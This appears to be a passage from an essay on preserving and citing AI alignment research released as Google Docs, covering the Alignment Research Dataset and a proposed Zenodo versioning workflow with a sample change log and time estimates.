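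There is also an audio version, narrated by Perrin Walker of TYPE III AUDIO for AI Safety Fundamentals, a set of courses run by BlueDot Impact. The recording preserves the wording at the time, since later edits to the Google Doc don't affect it. However, it lacks the diagrams that the report relies on for much of its explanation, and it is hard to search for a particular sentence. The episode notes give the Google Doc as the source, so listeners who want to see the diagrams have to return to a document that may have changed or disappeared.

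In *Researching Alignment Research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) made the largest attempt to collect this literature. They gathered alignment research from arXiv, LessWrong, blogs, books, newsletters and recorded talks, and used it to study how the field was growing and dividing into subfields. They thought sharing ideas across so many media helped researchers move quickly but made the field hard for newcomers to follow. They cited works by Carlsmith and Cotra as their examples of "semi-publicly shared manuscripts".

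The code for Kirchner and colleagues' dataset has a separate section for Google Docs, but the table of sources in their paper has no such category. For reports available only as PDFs, they used grobid, a program that turns scientific PDFs into structured text. A report released as a Google Doc could therefore have entered the dataset as a PDF or through the Google Docs section, or it could be missing.

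Papers from arXiv were much easier to document. According to the README file of the *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, each arXiv entry recorded the paper's version, its publication date and when the data last changed. The README also shows that version 1.0 of the dataset, from June 2022, was available through a Google Drive link, so the project had the same weakness as some of the works it collected.

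Volunteers now maintain a successor on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets. This *AI Alignment Research Dataset* has 14,271 entries and a category for individual documents, "special_docs", where a Google Docs report would most naturally go. Every entry includes the full text, a web address and a publication date, so it is more useful for checking a citation than an undated PDF.

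Its suggested citation, however, gives the paper a different title and an arXiv number that cannot exist. These numbers begin with the year and month, and this one would require a 22nd month, so readers cannot use it to find the paper.

### An example of a durable release

ARC could have kept its report in Google Docs and still created a lasting record by exporting a PDF on the day of release and putting it on Zenodo, a free research archive run by the physics laboratory CERN. This would not have required converting the text to LaTeX. Zenodo gives each version its own DOI, plus one that always leads to the newest version. An author can reserve the DOI before publishing and put it on the PDF's first page.

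The Google Doc would stay online for readers who wanted to comment, with a link to the PDF at the top and a note about which one to cite. ARC would give the public comment access instead of view access, so readers could see one another's objections beside the text. When it made a significant correction, it would add an entry to a change log and upload a new PDF. An imaginary log might read:

| Version | Date | Change |
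|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 14 December 2021 | First public version |
| 1.1 | 31 January 2022 | Corrected a sentence about the direct translator; completed an unfinished footnote |
| 1.2 | 9 March 2022 | Added a link to the contest results and the new counterexamples |
| 1.3 | 31 December 2022 | Added a note on whether the forecast for 2022 came true |

With this log, Friedl and colleagues could have cited version 1.3 when they criticised the word "latent", and ARC could then have clarified the term in version 1.4.

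The first release would take a little under two hours, on a rough estimate for a report of about a hundred pages:

| Task | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Export the PDF and check its figures, exponents and links | 60 |
| Add a version number, date and preferred citation | 10 |
| Create the Zenodo record and upload the file | 20 |
| Start the change log and link the Google Doc to the PDF | 10 |
| Set the access and test the link while signed out | 5 |
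| Add the DOI to the release post | 5 |
| **Total** | **110** |

Each later version might take another 40 minutes, mostly for checking the new PDF, so the three revisions in the example would bring the total to just under four hours. This is far less than the 89 hours one author spent turning a forum post into an arXiv paper, because nobody has to rewrite anything or change the layout. The total excludes reading and answering comments, which could easily take longer than everything else. An author who found this too much could switch the document back to view access.

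Cotra's report would need more work because it consists of four documents, a spreadsheet and a notebook of code. A single Zenodo record can hold all of these, so she would not have to merge them. She might need half a day to export each part separately and check that the links between them led to the saved files and not back to Google Drive.
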